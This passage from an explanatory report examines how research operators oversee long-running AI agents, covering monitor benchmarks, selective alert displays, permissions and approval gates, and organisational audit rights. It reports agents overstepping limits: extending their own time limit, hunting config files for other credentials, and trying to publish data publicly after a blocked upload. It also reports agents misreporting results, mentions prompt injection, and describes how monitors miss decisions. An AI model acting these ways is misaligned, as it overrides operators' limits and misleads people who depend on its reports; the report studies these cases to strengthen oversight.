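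| Disputed decisions named (verification point alignment) | 0.480 | 0.493 |
| Evidence hit rate | 0.550 | 0.610 |

The graph helps most clearly with finding the lines that changed. But GPT-5.6 Sol did not describe the changes any better, and it improved only slightly at naming the decision that a user later disputed. The graph seems to help a model more with finding evidence than with understanding it.

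The hit rate rose from 0.55 to 0.61, which is six more sessions out of 100 and could partly be chance. All eight models improved on this score, which makes chance less likely, although they all read the same sessions. Even with the graph, the best monitors cited none of the reference evidence in 39 of the 100 sessions.

The instructions also made the task easier than it would be in practice, where an operator cannot tell a monitor how many problems a run contains. They specified that every SilentSwap project contained exactly five changes and that every FeedbackTrace session contained a decision for the user to confirm.

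The models did worse on longer records. Sun and colleagues divided the FeedbackTrace sessions into three groups by length and averaged the hit rates of three models. Without the graph, the average fell from 0.667 for the shortest sessions to 0.422 for the longest. The graph raised the average for the longest group by 0.108, to about 0.53. Length may not explain the whole drop, because long sessions may differ from short ones in other ways.

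Even the long sessions are short by research standards. Their median length was about 86,000 tokens, while the table-data project that Pilditch and colleagues analysed with Transect ran to almost 13 million, roughly 150 times as many. The FeedbackTrace test gives the monitor the entire record at once, up to one million tokens. A project as long as the table-data one would not fit, so the operator would have to split it up and could miss connections between distant steps.

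Better retrieval would solve only part of the problem. Sun and colleagues examined the failures of three models that used the graph. In every failed FeedbackTrace session, and in about 70% to 80% of the failures in the other two parts, the monitor had the reference evidence but still misjudged the decision or failed to describe it fully.

The scores that depend on model judges also need some caution. When GPT-5.6 Sol worked without the graph on SilentSwap, one judge gave its answers 0.535 for localization correctness and the other gave the same answers 0.320. The two judges agreed in 40 of 48 comparisons, however, on whether the graph helped or hurt. The localization score and the evidence hit rate are safer to quote because fixed rules produce them.

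### The cost of false alarms

To save the operator's attention, a monitor must also avoid raising alerts when nothing needs a decision. In a separate test with three models, Sun and colleagues had the monitor decide whether an alert was warranted. They used 50 examples that warranted an alert and 50 that did not from each part of the benchmark. The results for FeedbackTrace follow, with the figure for the graph second in each pair.

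| Model | Alerts when warranted | Alerts when not warranted |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 90% → 94% | 88% → 84% |
| Kimi K3 | 50% → 58% | 40% → 30% |
| GLM-5.3 | 46% → 54% | 36% → 16% |

Across the three parts, the graph increased correct alerts in all nine comparisons and reduced false alerts in eight. The exception was GPT-5.6 Luna on silent changes, where false alerts rose from 52% to 58%. The test may slightly overstate the monitors' performance, since it counts an alert as correct even if the monitor gives the wrong reason for it.

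False alarms matter more when consequential decisions are rare. Suppose an operator divides a long run into 100 stretches, and 5 of them contain a decision worth seeing. At the rates in the table, GLM-5.3 with the graph would flag only about 18 stretches, but it would catch just 2.7 of the 5 on average. GPT-5.6 Luna would catch almost all 5 but flag about 85 stretches, so the operator would still have to read most of the log.

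### Five research tasks in Codex

Sun and colleagues also added the graph to Codex, OpenAI's harness, and tried it on five research tasks adapted from publicly reported problems. The added software prompts Codex to review a plan before carrying it out, and to review its changes and results before reporting. Codex does these reviews itself, using checklists and tools for retrieving evidence. Codex ran each task once with the reviews and once without.

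| Task | Without the reviews | With the reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Choose a classifier setting when the plan does not rank accuracy and recall | Chose accuracy, let recall fall from 100% to 33%, and explained afterwards | Asked the user, who chose accuracy |
| Compare a new search method with a saved baseline after a technical failure | Switched to a fallback without noticing that it changed the randomisation | Restored the randomisation and reran the comparison, which the new method still won |
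| Choose between training configurations | Reported a gain of 3.33 percentage points | Found that 8 of 80 added samples came from the validation data, and kept the baseline |
| Check that a pipeline can reach a live service | Reported that the check had passed | Found that the check had reused a stored response, and reported the connection as unverified |
| Compare two optimisers | Recommended the one that had 167 tuning runs over the one that had a single run | Reported the higher score but said that unequal searches prevented it from crediting the optimiser alone |

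A research operator would want to see these kinds of decision. In the classifier task, the user made the same choice Codex had made without being asked, but did so before Codex delivered the configuration. In the optimiser task, accuracy rose from 85.4% to 89.6%, and the reviews changed only Codex's claim about what caused the rise.

The five tasks are illustrations, and one run in each condition is too few to show how often the reviews would work. It's also unclear how much the graph contributed. The checklists cover randomisation, search budgets and the separation of data, which are the problems in three of the tasks, so they might have worked as well without the graph. Sun and colleagues do not report that comparison. Codex also decided what to disclose about its own work, so these cases provide little evidence about an agent that overlooks the same problem twice.

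### Monitors on research runs

AgentMonBench cannot show whether a monitor would work on research, but *RIDAR* (Siow, Xin and colleagues, 2026) tests one on runs in machine learning and mathematics. The monitor looks for 14 types of research integrity violation, including tuning a method on test data, citing sources that don't exist and drawing conclusions the evidence does not support. One model reads the log in segments and proposes findings. A second model, from a different company, checks each finding and searches for omissions, while ordinary software makes sure that no segment is skipped.

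Seventeen researchers marked violations in 60 runs averaging about 800 steps each. The system found 83.3% of these violations, and 87.1% of its findings matched one the researchers had marked. These results are encouraging, but the system still missed about one in six violations, and a model decided which findings matched. Performance also depended heavily on the checker model. When Siow and colleagues replaced GPT-5.6 Sol with GPT-5.6 Luna, the share of violations found fell by 28.9 percentage points.

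The system then found violations in 299 of 300 further runs. Full research projects averaged 17.6 findings each. Across all the runs, more than half of the findings concerned misleading reports of the work or inflated claims about its contribution. An operator could read a project's findings much faster than its log, but would still need to know which ones change the result. A selective display therefore has to rank problems as well as detect them.

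Siow and colleagues also tried a version that monitors the run in progress and sends corrections to the agent. It reduced the average number of violations left at the end from 14.9 to 9.4, but it missed some that the full review caught, partly because certain violations become apparent only from the complete run. For example, if an assistant searches 5 settings for the baseline and later searches 20 for the candidate, a monitor cannot detect the unequal treatment until the second search.

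### How people read a shorter display

The display also has to help the person who reads it. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar et al., 2026) reports three studies, each with twelve participants, of how people check a web-browsing agent.

In the first study, participants used an ordinary display that lists every step. One task was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual aquarium passes, and ten of twelve attempts gave the wrong answer. In six, the agent estimated a child's ticket price because it could not find the real one, and only three of the six participants noticed. The estimate was in effect a consequential decision, but the list of steps did little to make it stand out.

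The second study compared three shorter displays: a flowchart of the agent's steps, an answer with citations, and a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Participants recognised the agent's wrong answers 39% of the time with the flowchart, 52% with the citations and 65% with the requirements and assumptions. Each display came with different tasks, which may account for some of the difference. Participants who accepted wrong answers often said that the process looked reasonable, which may explain why the flowchart did worst.

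For the third study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues built a new interface around requirements and assumptions. Participants found errors about 0.65 standard deviations faster with it, but their accuracy did not meaningfully improve. When they missed an error, they were 0.85 standard deviations more confident that the agent was right. The study had only twelve participants, so it could have missed a modest gain in accuracy. The increase in misplaced confidence is still a concern, because an operator who sees every requirement ticked may have less reason to open the log.

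### What the filter leaves out

The most serious objection to a selective display is that the operator never sees what the filter misses. A long log may overwhelm operators, but they can see that there is more to read. When the list of decisions is empty, they can't tell whether the run was sound or the monitor failed.

Fixed categories make this worse because they reflect the problems people already expect. *Hodoscope* (2026) describes a method that doesn't need them. It breaks runs into single actions, summarises each one, and places similar actions close together on a map. It then compares groups of runs, such as those of two models on the same tasks, and highlights areas where one group is unusually dense. A person decides whether anything in those areas is wrong. The method uncovered a previously unknown flaw in a coding benchmark, where agents could recover the correct code from the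 project's version history. The flaw had inflated the scores of five models.

This is a partial answer, because the method needs several groups of runs to compare. A company platform team may have them, but a doctoral student with one overnight run probably does not. Even with several groups, behaviour common to all of them would not stand out.

A simpler safeguard is to read a random sample of what the monitor did not flag. If an operator reads 20 stretches and finds nothing important, the true share of stretches with a missed decision could still be as high as 14%, at 95% confidence. A sample this small can easily miss rare problems, but it would expose a monitor that regularly misses decisions.

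### The invented run on a selective display

A useful display for the invented run would have three entries, each with a link to the evidence and a decision for the operator to make.

| Decision | Evidence | Question for the operator |
|---|---|---|
| Dropped 412 of 6,000 rows | The line in the script that removes incomplete rows, and the row counts before and after | Should the result cover records with missing values? |
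| Searched 20 settings for the candidate and 5 for the baseline | Both search scripts and their scores | Should the assistant repeat the comparison with equal searches? |
| Overwrote the group's shared results file | The command and the earlier version of the file | Should the assistant restore the old contents? |

The monitor should flag both the dropped rows and the unequal search, provided the operator has switched on full recording. Sun and colleagues use the exclusion of incomplete records as their opening example of a decision that a user should verify, and the unequal search closely resembles the optimiser task in Codex. What the monitor flags also depends on its instructions. If it followed the FeedbackTrace prompt, it would report only the decision that is most important to confirm and leave out at least two of the three here.

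The operator can read the entries about the rows and the search the next morning, but the entry about the shared file may come too late to prevent the loss. For that, the operator would have to see the question before the command ran, or deny the assistant write access to the file.

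## Setting permissions, approvals and stopping points in advance

Denying write access protects the shared file even when nobody is available to read an alert. Passi and Singh call this kind of preparation steering and divide it into configuration and guidance. Configuration sets the boundaries an agent must work within, such as the folders it can reach, its budget and the actions that need approval. Guidance tells the agent how to work within those boundaries, through instructions, background information and corrections to its plan.

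The case for setting limits in advance is strongest when the damage would be permanent, because an operator reading a log learns of it only afterwards. Limits also take less attention than reading logs, because nobody has to pick out the harmful command from hundreds of ordinary ones.

A limit also works without knowledge of the agent's intent. Anthropic lists four reasons why an agent might take a dangerous action. It may go further than the user wanted in order to help, or misjudge what the action will affect. Text planted in a file or web page may hijack it (prompt injection). Or the model may pursue a goal of its own. Blocking the action prevents the harm in all four cases, whereas a reviewer with a log would still have to work out which one applied.

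How much freedom to give a model is also a separate question from how capable it is. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) argues for treating autonomy as a deliberate design decision, so an operator can reasonably give a very capable model few permissions.

To set a rule in advance, the operator has to foresee the action and describe it in terms that software can check. Software can easily detect a write to a protected folder, but a rule against drawing too strong a conclusion from an experiment is much harder to write.

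### Matching the limit to the action

A useful way to choose a limit is to ask whether the operator could undo the action.

| Research action | Can the operator undo it? | Suitable control |
|---|---|---|
| Editing scripts or filtering a copy of the data | Yes, if the harness keeps earlier versions | Free access to one folder, with rollback |
| Running a long training job | The operator can stop it but can't recover the computing time | Budget and pause |
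| Overwriting or deleting a shared file | Only from a copy | Read-only access or an approval gate |
| Cancelling a colleague's job | Only back to the last saved point | Credentials that cover the assistant's own jobs |
| Reading confidential records | No, once a hosted model has received them | Limits on what the assistant can read |
| Uploading data, publishing code or sending email | No | Network limits and an approval gate |

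The simplest limits are on reading and writing files. The assistant can have free use of its own folder, where mistakes are easy to reverse, and read-only access to the group's data. Confidential records need a limit on reading as well, because once the harness has sent them to a model on another company's servers, the operator can't take them back.

Limiting network access is a good way to control uploads, publication and messages. Anthropic describes an internal case in which an upload to a company drive failed and Claude tried to publish the same report on a public code-sharing site. Auto mode, the automated check that is replacing permission requests in Claude Code, blocked the attempt and prompted the user to decide what to do next. Cutting off the network would also have prevented the attempt, but a research assistant usually needs network access to look up papers and install software.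 An operator can instead allow only certain sites, although a request to a permitted site can still send data out, for instance in the web address.

Budgets cap the time, storage, money or tool calls a run can use. They suit training jobs and paid services, where the operator can stop further use but can't recover what has already been used. The agent should not be able to alter the program that enforces the budget, as the AI Scientist's attempt to extend its own time limit shows. Staying within budget doesn't show that the research is good. The agent in the table-data project used less than half of its model budget and still gave up on new ideas within fourteen hours.

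Approval gates suit actions that are rare, hard to reverse and easy for software to recognise, such as submitting a paper or deleting a dataset. In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Claude classified almost a million tool calls and judged 0.8% of them irreversible. If that share applied to the 554 tool calls of the main agent in the table-data project, a gate on irreversible actions would have interrupted the operator four or five times. The share may well be different for research, and Claude judged each call without seeing the wider system around it. Gates can also delay work, since an assistant that reaches one at night may do nothing until morning unless it has other tasks.

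A pause lets the operator inspect or correct the run, but it helps only if the detection delay is short. A stopping rule set in advance avoids this problem. If auto mode blocks three actions in a row or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user, or ends the process if the run is unattended.

Rollback returns files to an earlier saved state. It suits scripts, drafts and copies of data, so the assistant can work on them without asking for approval. It can't recall an email or restore a file that nobody saved.

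Credentials are the passwords and tokens that give an assistant access to a cluster, database or code repository. Revoking them cuts off that access even if the assistant is still running, provided someone on duty has the authority to do it. Revoking them also limits the damage from a leak. When one of the agents that Kirgis and colleagues studied committed an access token to its project's repository, nobody could rule out that someone had copied it, but revoking the token would make any copies useless.

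The assistant should have its own credentials, so that revoking them doesn't lock out a colleague. They should cover only what the task requires. In one of Anthropic's internal incidents, an agent hit an authentication error and began searching configuration files for other tokens. In another, a user said "cancel my job", and the agent tried to delete the job with the most similar name, which could have belonged to someone else. Credentials restricted to the user's own jobs would have prevented the agent from deleting another person's job.

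### The shared results file

In the invented run, read-only access to the group's results folder would have made the overwrite fail with an error message. The assistant could then have saved its scores in its own folder for the operator to merge in the morning. The restriction would hardly have hindered the work, since the comparison doesn't depend on the shared file.

If the assistant did have to update the file, requiring approval would protect the contents, but a request made at 2 a.m. might wait until nine. The harness could instead save each update as a new version, so that the run could continue and the operator could restore the old contents if needed. Restoring them would not correct a figure that a colleague had already copied into a paper.

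Auto mode might not have prevented the loss. It checks shell commands, but it lets Claude edit files inside the project folder without a check because users can normally review and reverse those edits through version control. The outcome would therefore depend on where the group kept the file and how the assistant wrote to it. If the file was in the project folder but not under version control, an ordinary edit could go through unchecked and leave no earlier version to restore.

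The other two consequential decisions are harder to prevent with permissions. The assistant needs to read the data and can filter its own copy, so no access rule would stop it from dropping 412 rows. A budget that allows each method the same number of training runs could prevent the unequal search, but a budget for tool calls would not, because the assistant could run each search as a single call.

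### Two designs for stepping in

Several research groups have built interfaces that combine these controls with a view of the agent's work. *ResearStudio* (Yang and Weng, 2025) describes one for deep-research agents, which search for information over many steps and write a report. Yang and Weng object that most such agents run in a "fire-and-forget" mode, in which users cannot correct errors until the end.

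ResearStudio is built around a planner and an executor, each run by a language model. The planner writes a to-do list in a text file, and the executor carries out the first unfinished item with tools for searching, handling files and running commands. The planner then reviews the result and updates the list. The user follows all of this on a web page. At any time, the user can change the code or data, or redirect the agent by editing the list.

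The interface shows every script before it runs, so the user can correct or disable it. Code runs in a sandbox, which isolates it from the rest of the computer, with a list of approved software packages. The system saves successive versions of each file, and the user can restore an earlier one with a click. Browser control is off unless the user switches it on. Yang and Weng left it off mainly for efficiency, because the models overused the browser and got little structured data from it, but this also reduces what the agent can do.

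When the user presses pause, the system holds all requests to the language models until the user resumes the run. This stops the agent from choosing another action, but a training script already running might continue. An operator who also wants to stop the script needs a control that acts on it directly.

Yang and Weng tested the system on GAIA, a benchmark of questions that require several steps and tools. It scored 74.09% on the test questions and 70.91% on the validation questions, compared with 67.36% for OpenAI's DeepResearch on the validation questions. The scores suggest that adding the controls doesn't have to weaken the agent, but they can't show whether people use the controls well, because the agent worked without human intervention. The tasks also took about 20 minutes on average, which is short enough for someone to watch.

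*AgentGUI* (Zhao, Sohn and colleagues, 2026) describes a dashboard for managing several long runs at once. It shows each agent at a desk in a pixel-art office. For each agent, the operator can open a feed that separates reasoning from tool calls and results, a timeline of how long each step took, a detailed debugging log, or a console that shows only the code the agent ran. Each desk has its own sandbox, and the operator can save the record and the files and restore them later.

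The operator can interrupt the agent's current turn with a message or switch models mid-task. They can also rewrite the task description, but the agent reads the new version only after it finishes its current turn, so an urgent correction has to be sent as an interrupting message.

AgentGUI also includes an automated manager, a language model that divides the task into criteria and judges each one against evidence it finds in the transcript and files. It then marks the task as solved or sends the agent back to work with a report. The manager runs on request or at set intervals while a desk is idle, so it would not stop a harmful command in progress.

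In a study with eight participants, Zhao and colleagues compared AgentGUI with the standard dashboard for Hermes, an open-source harness. Participants answered questions about what an agent had done and which files it had produced. They took an average of 90 seconds per question with AgentGUI and 145 seconds with the standard dashboard. Their average accuracy was 93% with AgentGUI and 80% with the standard dashboard, although one participant's score of 50% lowered the second average. The participants knew what to look for and had guidance on where to find it, so the study measures how quickly people can look things up. It doesn't show whether they would notice an unexpected problem.

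In a second experiment, Zhao and colleagues tested the manager. Agents had to produce 15 files from a synthetic patient record, and the team ran each model size 50 times.

| Model size (billions of parameters) | Completed before the audit | Completed after one audit |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 10% | 26% |
| 2 | 54% | 70% |
| 4 | 44% | 78% |
| 9 | 92% | 98% |

The audits took little compute, with the manager using less than 1% of the tokens. But the scores were based on whether the files existed, not on what was in them. The agents also got another chance to work, and there was no comparison group that was only told to continue, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from the audit.

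The low starting figure for the 4-billion-parameter model probably reflects a permission limit. The model tended to write file paths in a form that the sandbox rejected, so some of its files were not saved until the audit flagged them as missing. An operator who restricts where an agent can write should check that the agent notices when a write fails.

Zhao and colleagues did not test people steering live agents either, so neither system comes with evidence that an operator would step in at the right moment.

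### Five runs without a permission request

An operator can sometimes set up a run so that nobody has to step in. In *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question*, Fujimura (2026) gave a coding agent a broad area (new technology applied to problems in society) and let it choose a question, run the study and write the paper. A person approved the instructions, supplied the key for a paid service and opened the terminal. That person would also have decided any permission requests, but the logs of the five runs record none.

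The instructions limited the agent to 12 hours for producing a draft and two more for responding to a review. It could use 10 GiB of storage, run at most two experiments at once for up to 30 minutes each, and spend up to $20 on calls to another model. The drafts took between 6.5 and 11.7 hours of active work, and those calls cost about $2 per run.

A count of zero requests is hard to interpret. The agents worked with public data and ran their computations on one laptop, so they may have needed nothing outside their permissions. Settings that rarely made them ask would produce the same count. The runs show that an autonomous study can finish without interrupting anyone, but not whether a person reviewing requests would have made good decisions.

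They also show the difference between a limit in the instructions and one that software enforces. Fujimura told the agent not to read the folders of earlier runs but did not block access to them. In three runs, after the harness condensed the agent's working context, the agent mistook an old message for a new one and extended its own deadline by up to 260 seconds. The mistake was harmless because every draft was at least 17 minutes early, but an operator who needs a firm deadline shouldn't rely on the agent to track the time.

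Resource limits can also affect which questions an agent proposes. In one development run, 7 of the agent's 15 candidate questions were about compression, storage, caching or removing duplicates, topics that resembled the constraints on the run. Fujimura later added an instruction not to take topics from the resource limits.

### When people stop reading the prompts

An approval gate protects a file only if the approver reads the request. Anthropic tested this with 1,053 paid testers who did coding work in an environment created for the study. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one permission prompt. Only 143 testers (13.6%) rejected it, while auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). Testers rejected about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

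Human review would have added little to the automated check. The testers caught only 6 of the 116 commands that auto mode allowed, so using both would still have let 110 through.

The study may exaggerate how careless people are in their own laboratories. The testers had no project to lose and may have assumed that nothing in the test could do real damage. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in showing that fewer interruptions are safe. But the setting was equally artificial throughout each session, so artificiality doesn't easily explain why people caught fewer commands later on. If the operator of the table-data project had received a prompt for each of the main agent's 554 tool calls, more than 500 would have come after the fiftieth.

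People also weaken the limits beforehand. In June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule that let Claude Code run some shell commands without asking. Anthropic found that 5% allowed every shell command, and another 43% allowed any program in a language such as Python, which gives almost the same freedom. Auto mode suspends the broadest of these rules while it is on. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission prompts switched off.

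An automated check makes different mistakes. In earlier tests, Anthropic found that auto mode wrongly blocked only 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary tool calls but missed 17% of 52 real actions in which Claude had gone beyond what the user wanted. With so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the check identified the danger but wrongly classed the action as one the user had approved. For example, a request to tidy up proposed code changes doesn't authorise the agent to overwrite the project's history.

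Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves. For a research operator, this suggests leaving routine commands to the automated check and keeping human approval for a few actions with serious and permanent effects.

### What the approval and interruption figures show

Anthropic's February study provides the most detailed figures on how people supervise Claude Code in ordinary use. Users with fewer than 50 sessions approved every action automatically in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the figure was over 40%. More experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% among users with around 10 sessions. A turn is the period from when Claude starts working until it stops.

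Anthropic suggests that, as users gain experience, they switch from approving each step to actively monitoring the work. But the technology news site The Decoder concluded from the same data that experienced users "don't intervene much more often". The interruption rate nearly doubles with experience, but even experienced users interrupt only about 9 of every 100 turns.

The figures describe what people do, not whether they do it well. Someone may approve everything because the agent has earned their trust or because they are tired of prompts. People also interrupt for different reasons. About 32% of interruptions supplied missing technical context or corrections, 17% came when Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much, and 7% came from users who already had enough help to continue alone. Nobody knows how many turns needed an interruption, so an interruption rate of 9% could be too low or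 too high.

The figures also don't prove that experience changes behaviour. Experienced users may attempt harder tasks, which need more correction, and new users started with settings that required them to approve each action. The data come from one company's product, mostly from software engineering, and predate auto mode becoming the default. Claude classified the reasons for the interruptions.

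The turns were also short, with a median of about 45 seconds and a 99.9th percentile of about 45 minutes, so these sessions are a poor guide to an assistant that works for twenty hours. Anthropic's data from other companies' agents are perhaps more relevant. Claude classified 87% of tool calls for the simplest tasks as having some human involvement, but only 67% for the most complex ones, and it tended to overestimate this involvement.

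### How much to put in the prompt

Permissions determine what an assistant can access, but the operator also has to decide how much of the method to specify. Passi and Singh watched the computational biology team debate this. A minimal prompt gave the agent a goal, the data and the desired output, while a maximal prompt also included intermediate steps, file conventions, helper functions and details to help it interpret the task.

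Too much detail in a prompt can spoil a benchmark. Rachel, who supervised the project, worried that a maximal prompt could "smuggle a solution" into the task, so that the agent would only be assembling an answer the scientists had already worked out. An operator who wants a sound result doesn't have that worry, but to write a maximal prompt they still have to think the task through and write it down, which removes much of the benefit of delegating. A minimal prompt saves that effort, but the agent then chooses the method and may make choices the operator would have rejected.

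Token use can also be surprising. In a small experiment, Ryo, the lead researcher, expected the minimal prompt to make the agent explore more and therefore produce more text. Instead, the agent used more tokens with the maximal prompt, and did slightly better. One small experiment can't establish a general rule. The team also wanted to know whether an agent would succeed repeatedly with the same prompt, and whether it would succeed when another scientist phrased the task differently.

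Long instructions don't guarantee that the agent will follow them. Fujimura's agent received about 9,700 words, including a detailed procedure for choosing a question, but nothing enforced the procedure's checks. In the last run, the agent wrote a rule in advance for when it should qualify its main claim, then ignored the rule in the abstract of its first draft. A separate reviewing agent caught the omission.

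A reasonable compromise is for the assistant to write a detailed plan and the operator to correct it before the run starts, since people seem to read plans more carefully than single commands. In the invented run, a plan that listed 5 settings to try for the baseline and 20 for the candidate would have let the operator equalise the searches before training began. This works only if the plan includes those numbers and the assistant keeps to the corrected plan.

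## Making the organisation responsible for oversight, not the single user

A read-only folder protects a file without supervision, but most other controls need a person to correct the plan, answer the approval request or decide whether the finding holds. This work usually falls to whoever started the run. Passi and Singh argue that the organisation deploying the agent should take on much of the responsibility, because a single user often lacks the time, authority or usable records for it.

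Passi and Singh warn that the user can become what the researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls a "moral crumple zone". Like the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash, this person absorbs the blame when an automated system fails, even though other people's decisions led to the failure. As an example of the underlying attitude, they cite OpenAI's 2025 announcement of an agent mode for ChatGPT, in which the company assured users that they were "always in control" because they could refuse permission or interrupt.

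Suppose the operator in the invented run is a doctoral student, and her group publishes the gain of 1.8 percentage points. When another group can't reproduce the result, her colleagues ask why she approved it. Nobody in the department had changed the default recording settings, so she could not have seen the unequal search in her log, and blaming her would not protect the next student.

Sharing responsibility for oversight could leave nobody responsible, and researchers normally answer for the papers they sign. Passi and Singh still consider users necessary to oversight, and their solution is to give particular people specific powers and the means to use them. Their fieldwork shows how hard it is for a user to spot an agent's mistakes, but it does not compare organisations that have made these changes with others that have not.

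### Who can stop a run or contest its result

Passi and Singh ask deployers to state who can halt an agent, revoke its credentials, require a rerun, inspect its log, escalate a concern, or contest an output before anyone relies on it. The organisation should provide time, training and staff for this work and treat it as part of the job. In science, the organisation also has to identify the expertise needed to judge whether a method is acceptable.

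They leave the choice of people to the organisation. A research group might divide the main powers like this:

| Power | Possible holder | Use in the invented run |
|---|---|---|
| Halt the run | The operator and someone on duty overnight | Stop the assistant when it starts to change shared files |
| Revoke credentials | The cluster's administrators | Cut off access to the shared folder |
| Require a rerun | The supervisor or a colleague who knows the method | Repeat the comparison with equal searches |
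| Inspect the log | The operator and an independent reviewer | Find the dropped rows and count the settings |
| Contest the result | Anyone in the group | Hold back the 1.8-point claim until the rerun finishes |

It makes sense to give many people a power when using it by mistake does little harm. A needless halt may waste a few hours, while a needless rerun uses up the computing budget. Anyone should be able to contest a result, because the first person to notice a problem may be a colleague whose numbers were in an overwritten file.

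These arrangements also have to grow as the assistant reaches more of the organisation's systems. Passi and Singh suggest that individual users should have controls and a way to contest results, teams should have review practices and escalation paths, and the organisation as a whole should have audit procedures. Funders, journals and regulators may add their own requirements.

### Incidents and audit rights

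An organisation should also decide in advance what counts as an incident, how people report one, and who can demand disclosure or an independent review. Passi and Singh want the definition to cover not just security breaches but also failures of research integrity, such as departures from the agreed method, problems with reproducibility, and outputs that weaken the evidence for a claim. Under that definition, the agent that used one fly to represent the whole group would have caused an incident, even though its numbers passed the benchmark.

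A definition this broad could produce too many reports. Judging by the monitor that Siow and colleagues tested, a laboratory that treated each violation as an incident would be investigating almost every run. It could instead tally minor problems and require a report only when one reaches a shared file, a draft or another person's work. Partial success is harder to classify. If an assistant completes 80% of a task, someone has to find out whether the rest is ordinary cleanup or a sign that the assistant started from a wrong assumption.

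Some AI companies have begun to write such rules. OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, published in September 2026, explains how the company will track, investigate and disclose cases of misalignment, in which a model behaves in ways people did not intend. OpenAI released it with six reports on behaviour from the previous six months. The framework gives outsiders a standard to hold the company to, but it is voluntary and OpenAI does the tracking. It also concerns OpenAI's own models, so a laboratory would still need its own rules for a skipped step in an analysis.

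Audit rights let a deployer investigate without relying on the vendor's goodwill. Passi and Singh recommend that deployers require, as a condition of adopting an agent, access to the logs relevant to an incident, the right to an independent assessment, and clear obligations on keeping and disclosing data. Deployers should ask for these before signing the contract, while they can still choose another product. A university may be able to negotiate such terms, but a student who accepts the standard conditions online probably can't.

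### How overseeing an agent wears people down

Authority and good records may not be enough if overseeing AI makes people worse at it. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) summarises this concern as "oversight degrades the overseer". The paper builds on Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 account of the irony of automation. As a machine takes over more of the work, its operator gets less practice and loses track of what is going on, and so is least prepared when the machine needs help. Passi co-wrote both publications, so neither independently supports the other.

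According to Mitchell and colleagues, the user of an agent has to pursue a goal while also judging whether each step towards it is safe and correct. Repeated approvals dull the user's attention, and delegating the analysis reduces the practice that would help them recognise bad analysis. Mitchell and colleagues also describe a possible feedback loop. If a developer treats approvals as evidence of success when training a model, a tired user who approves any fluent summary trains the model to write summaries that are easy to skim, which makes careful review even less likely.

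The evidence is stronger for some of these steps than for others. Anthropic's test with dangerous commands supports the claim about attention, since testers caught fewer of them later in a session. Mitchell and colleagues also cite research in which experienced developers treated a coding agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do. The case for a lasting loss of skill relies more on self-reports and on studies of other uses of AI, and the feedback loop is still a hypothesis. One of those studies found reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model, but this is weak evidence about whether scientists will get worse at reading logs over time.

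Mitchell and colleagues distinguish agents from search engines. A search engine returns a document for the user to assess, whereas an agent needs the user to authorise actions in a plan already under way. The difference is real, but it doesn't prove that people can't adapt to agents as they did to search engines, which critics might argue they will. Mitchell and colleagues accept that better displays and logs would help, but point out that no interface can fully make up for a long session or a reviewer who doesn't know the subject, both of which the organisation can deal with.

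An organisation can divide long runs into shifts, enforce breaks, rotate people between tasks, and have them regularly do the underlying work without AI. If three people share a twenty-hour run, each watches for just under seven hours. A company platform team might manage that, but a doctoral student can't. Two research groups could more realistically agree to review each other's finished runs.

Such an exchange would also help separate roles, so that the person overseeing the work does not benefit from approving it. The student in the invented run may need the 1.8 points for her thesis, so someone else should decide whether the comparison was fair. A laboratory that rewards people for the number of experiments they finish also discourages oversight, because anyone who stops to read a log will look unproductive.

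Mitchell and colleagues also suggest planting known errors in an agent's output to see whether the reviewer catches them. A missed error could trigger a break, a change of task or more training. Small tests are imprecise. If a reviewer catches 6 of 10 planted errors, the true detection rate could plausibly be from 26% to 88%. The laboratory should plant the errors in a copy of the output, or one may end up in a paper.

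An organisation can also track how long reviews take and how often reviewers disagree with the agent. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that this is workplace surveillance and that managers could use the data to judge performance. Reviewers may also learn to satisfy the measure, for instance by leaving a log open while they do something else. It seems safer to use the results to adjust schedules than to rank people.

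### Outside reviewers and what they can publish

An organisation may also have reasons to overlook its own failures, which is an argument for outside review. The most developed examples come from METR's work with AI companies, some of it on models not yet public. In January 2025, METR argued that testing before release is not an adequate way to manage risk, because a model can be dangerous while only its developer is using it.

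METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a pilot assessment of AI agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw reasoning text. Raw text is valuable because a reviewer who receives only a summary depends on what the company chose to include. METR's *June 2026 progress report* concludes that assessing a company periodically is a much more promising way to assess misalignment risk than a single assessment when a model becomes public. A company may use a model internally for months, and the model's permissions and monitoring can change during that time.

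In July 2026, METR also outlined how independent researchers could investigate a model's behaviour after an incident, including what access they might need and how they should share their findings. Three reviews from 2026 show that both access and publication were negotiated. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review* describes an exercise at OpenAI by METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. For METR, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed part of Anthropic's risk report in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research.

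| Review | What the reviewers could see | Terms of publication |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's monitoring system, July to August | Internal code and documents, and some technical staff | A full report for OpenAI and a broad summary for the public. OpenAI could redact the summary, and the reviewers could not independently disclose the redactions |
| Anthropic's August risk report, reviewed in October | Only Anthropic's internal version of the report | Anthropic could veto the review or redact any part of it |
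| AI's effect on research at Anthropic, published in November | Extensive internal evidence | Anthropic could redact non-public information. METR could disclose that it had done so and whether the findings depended on it |

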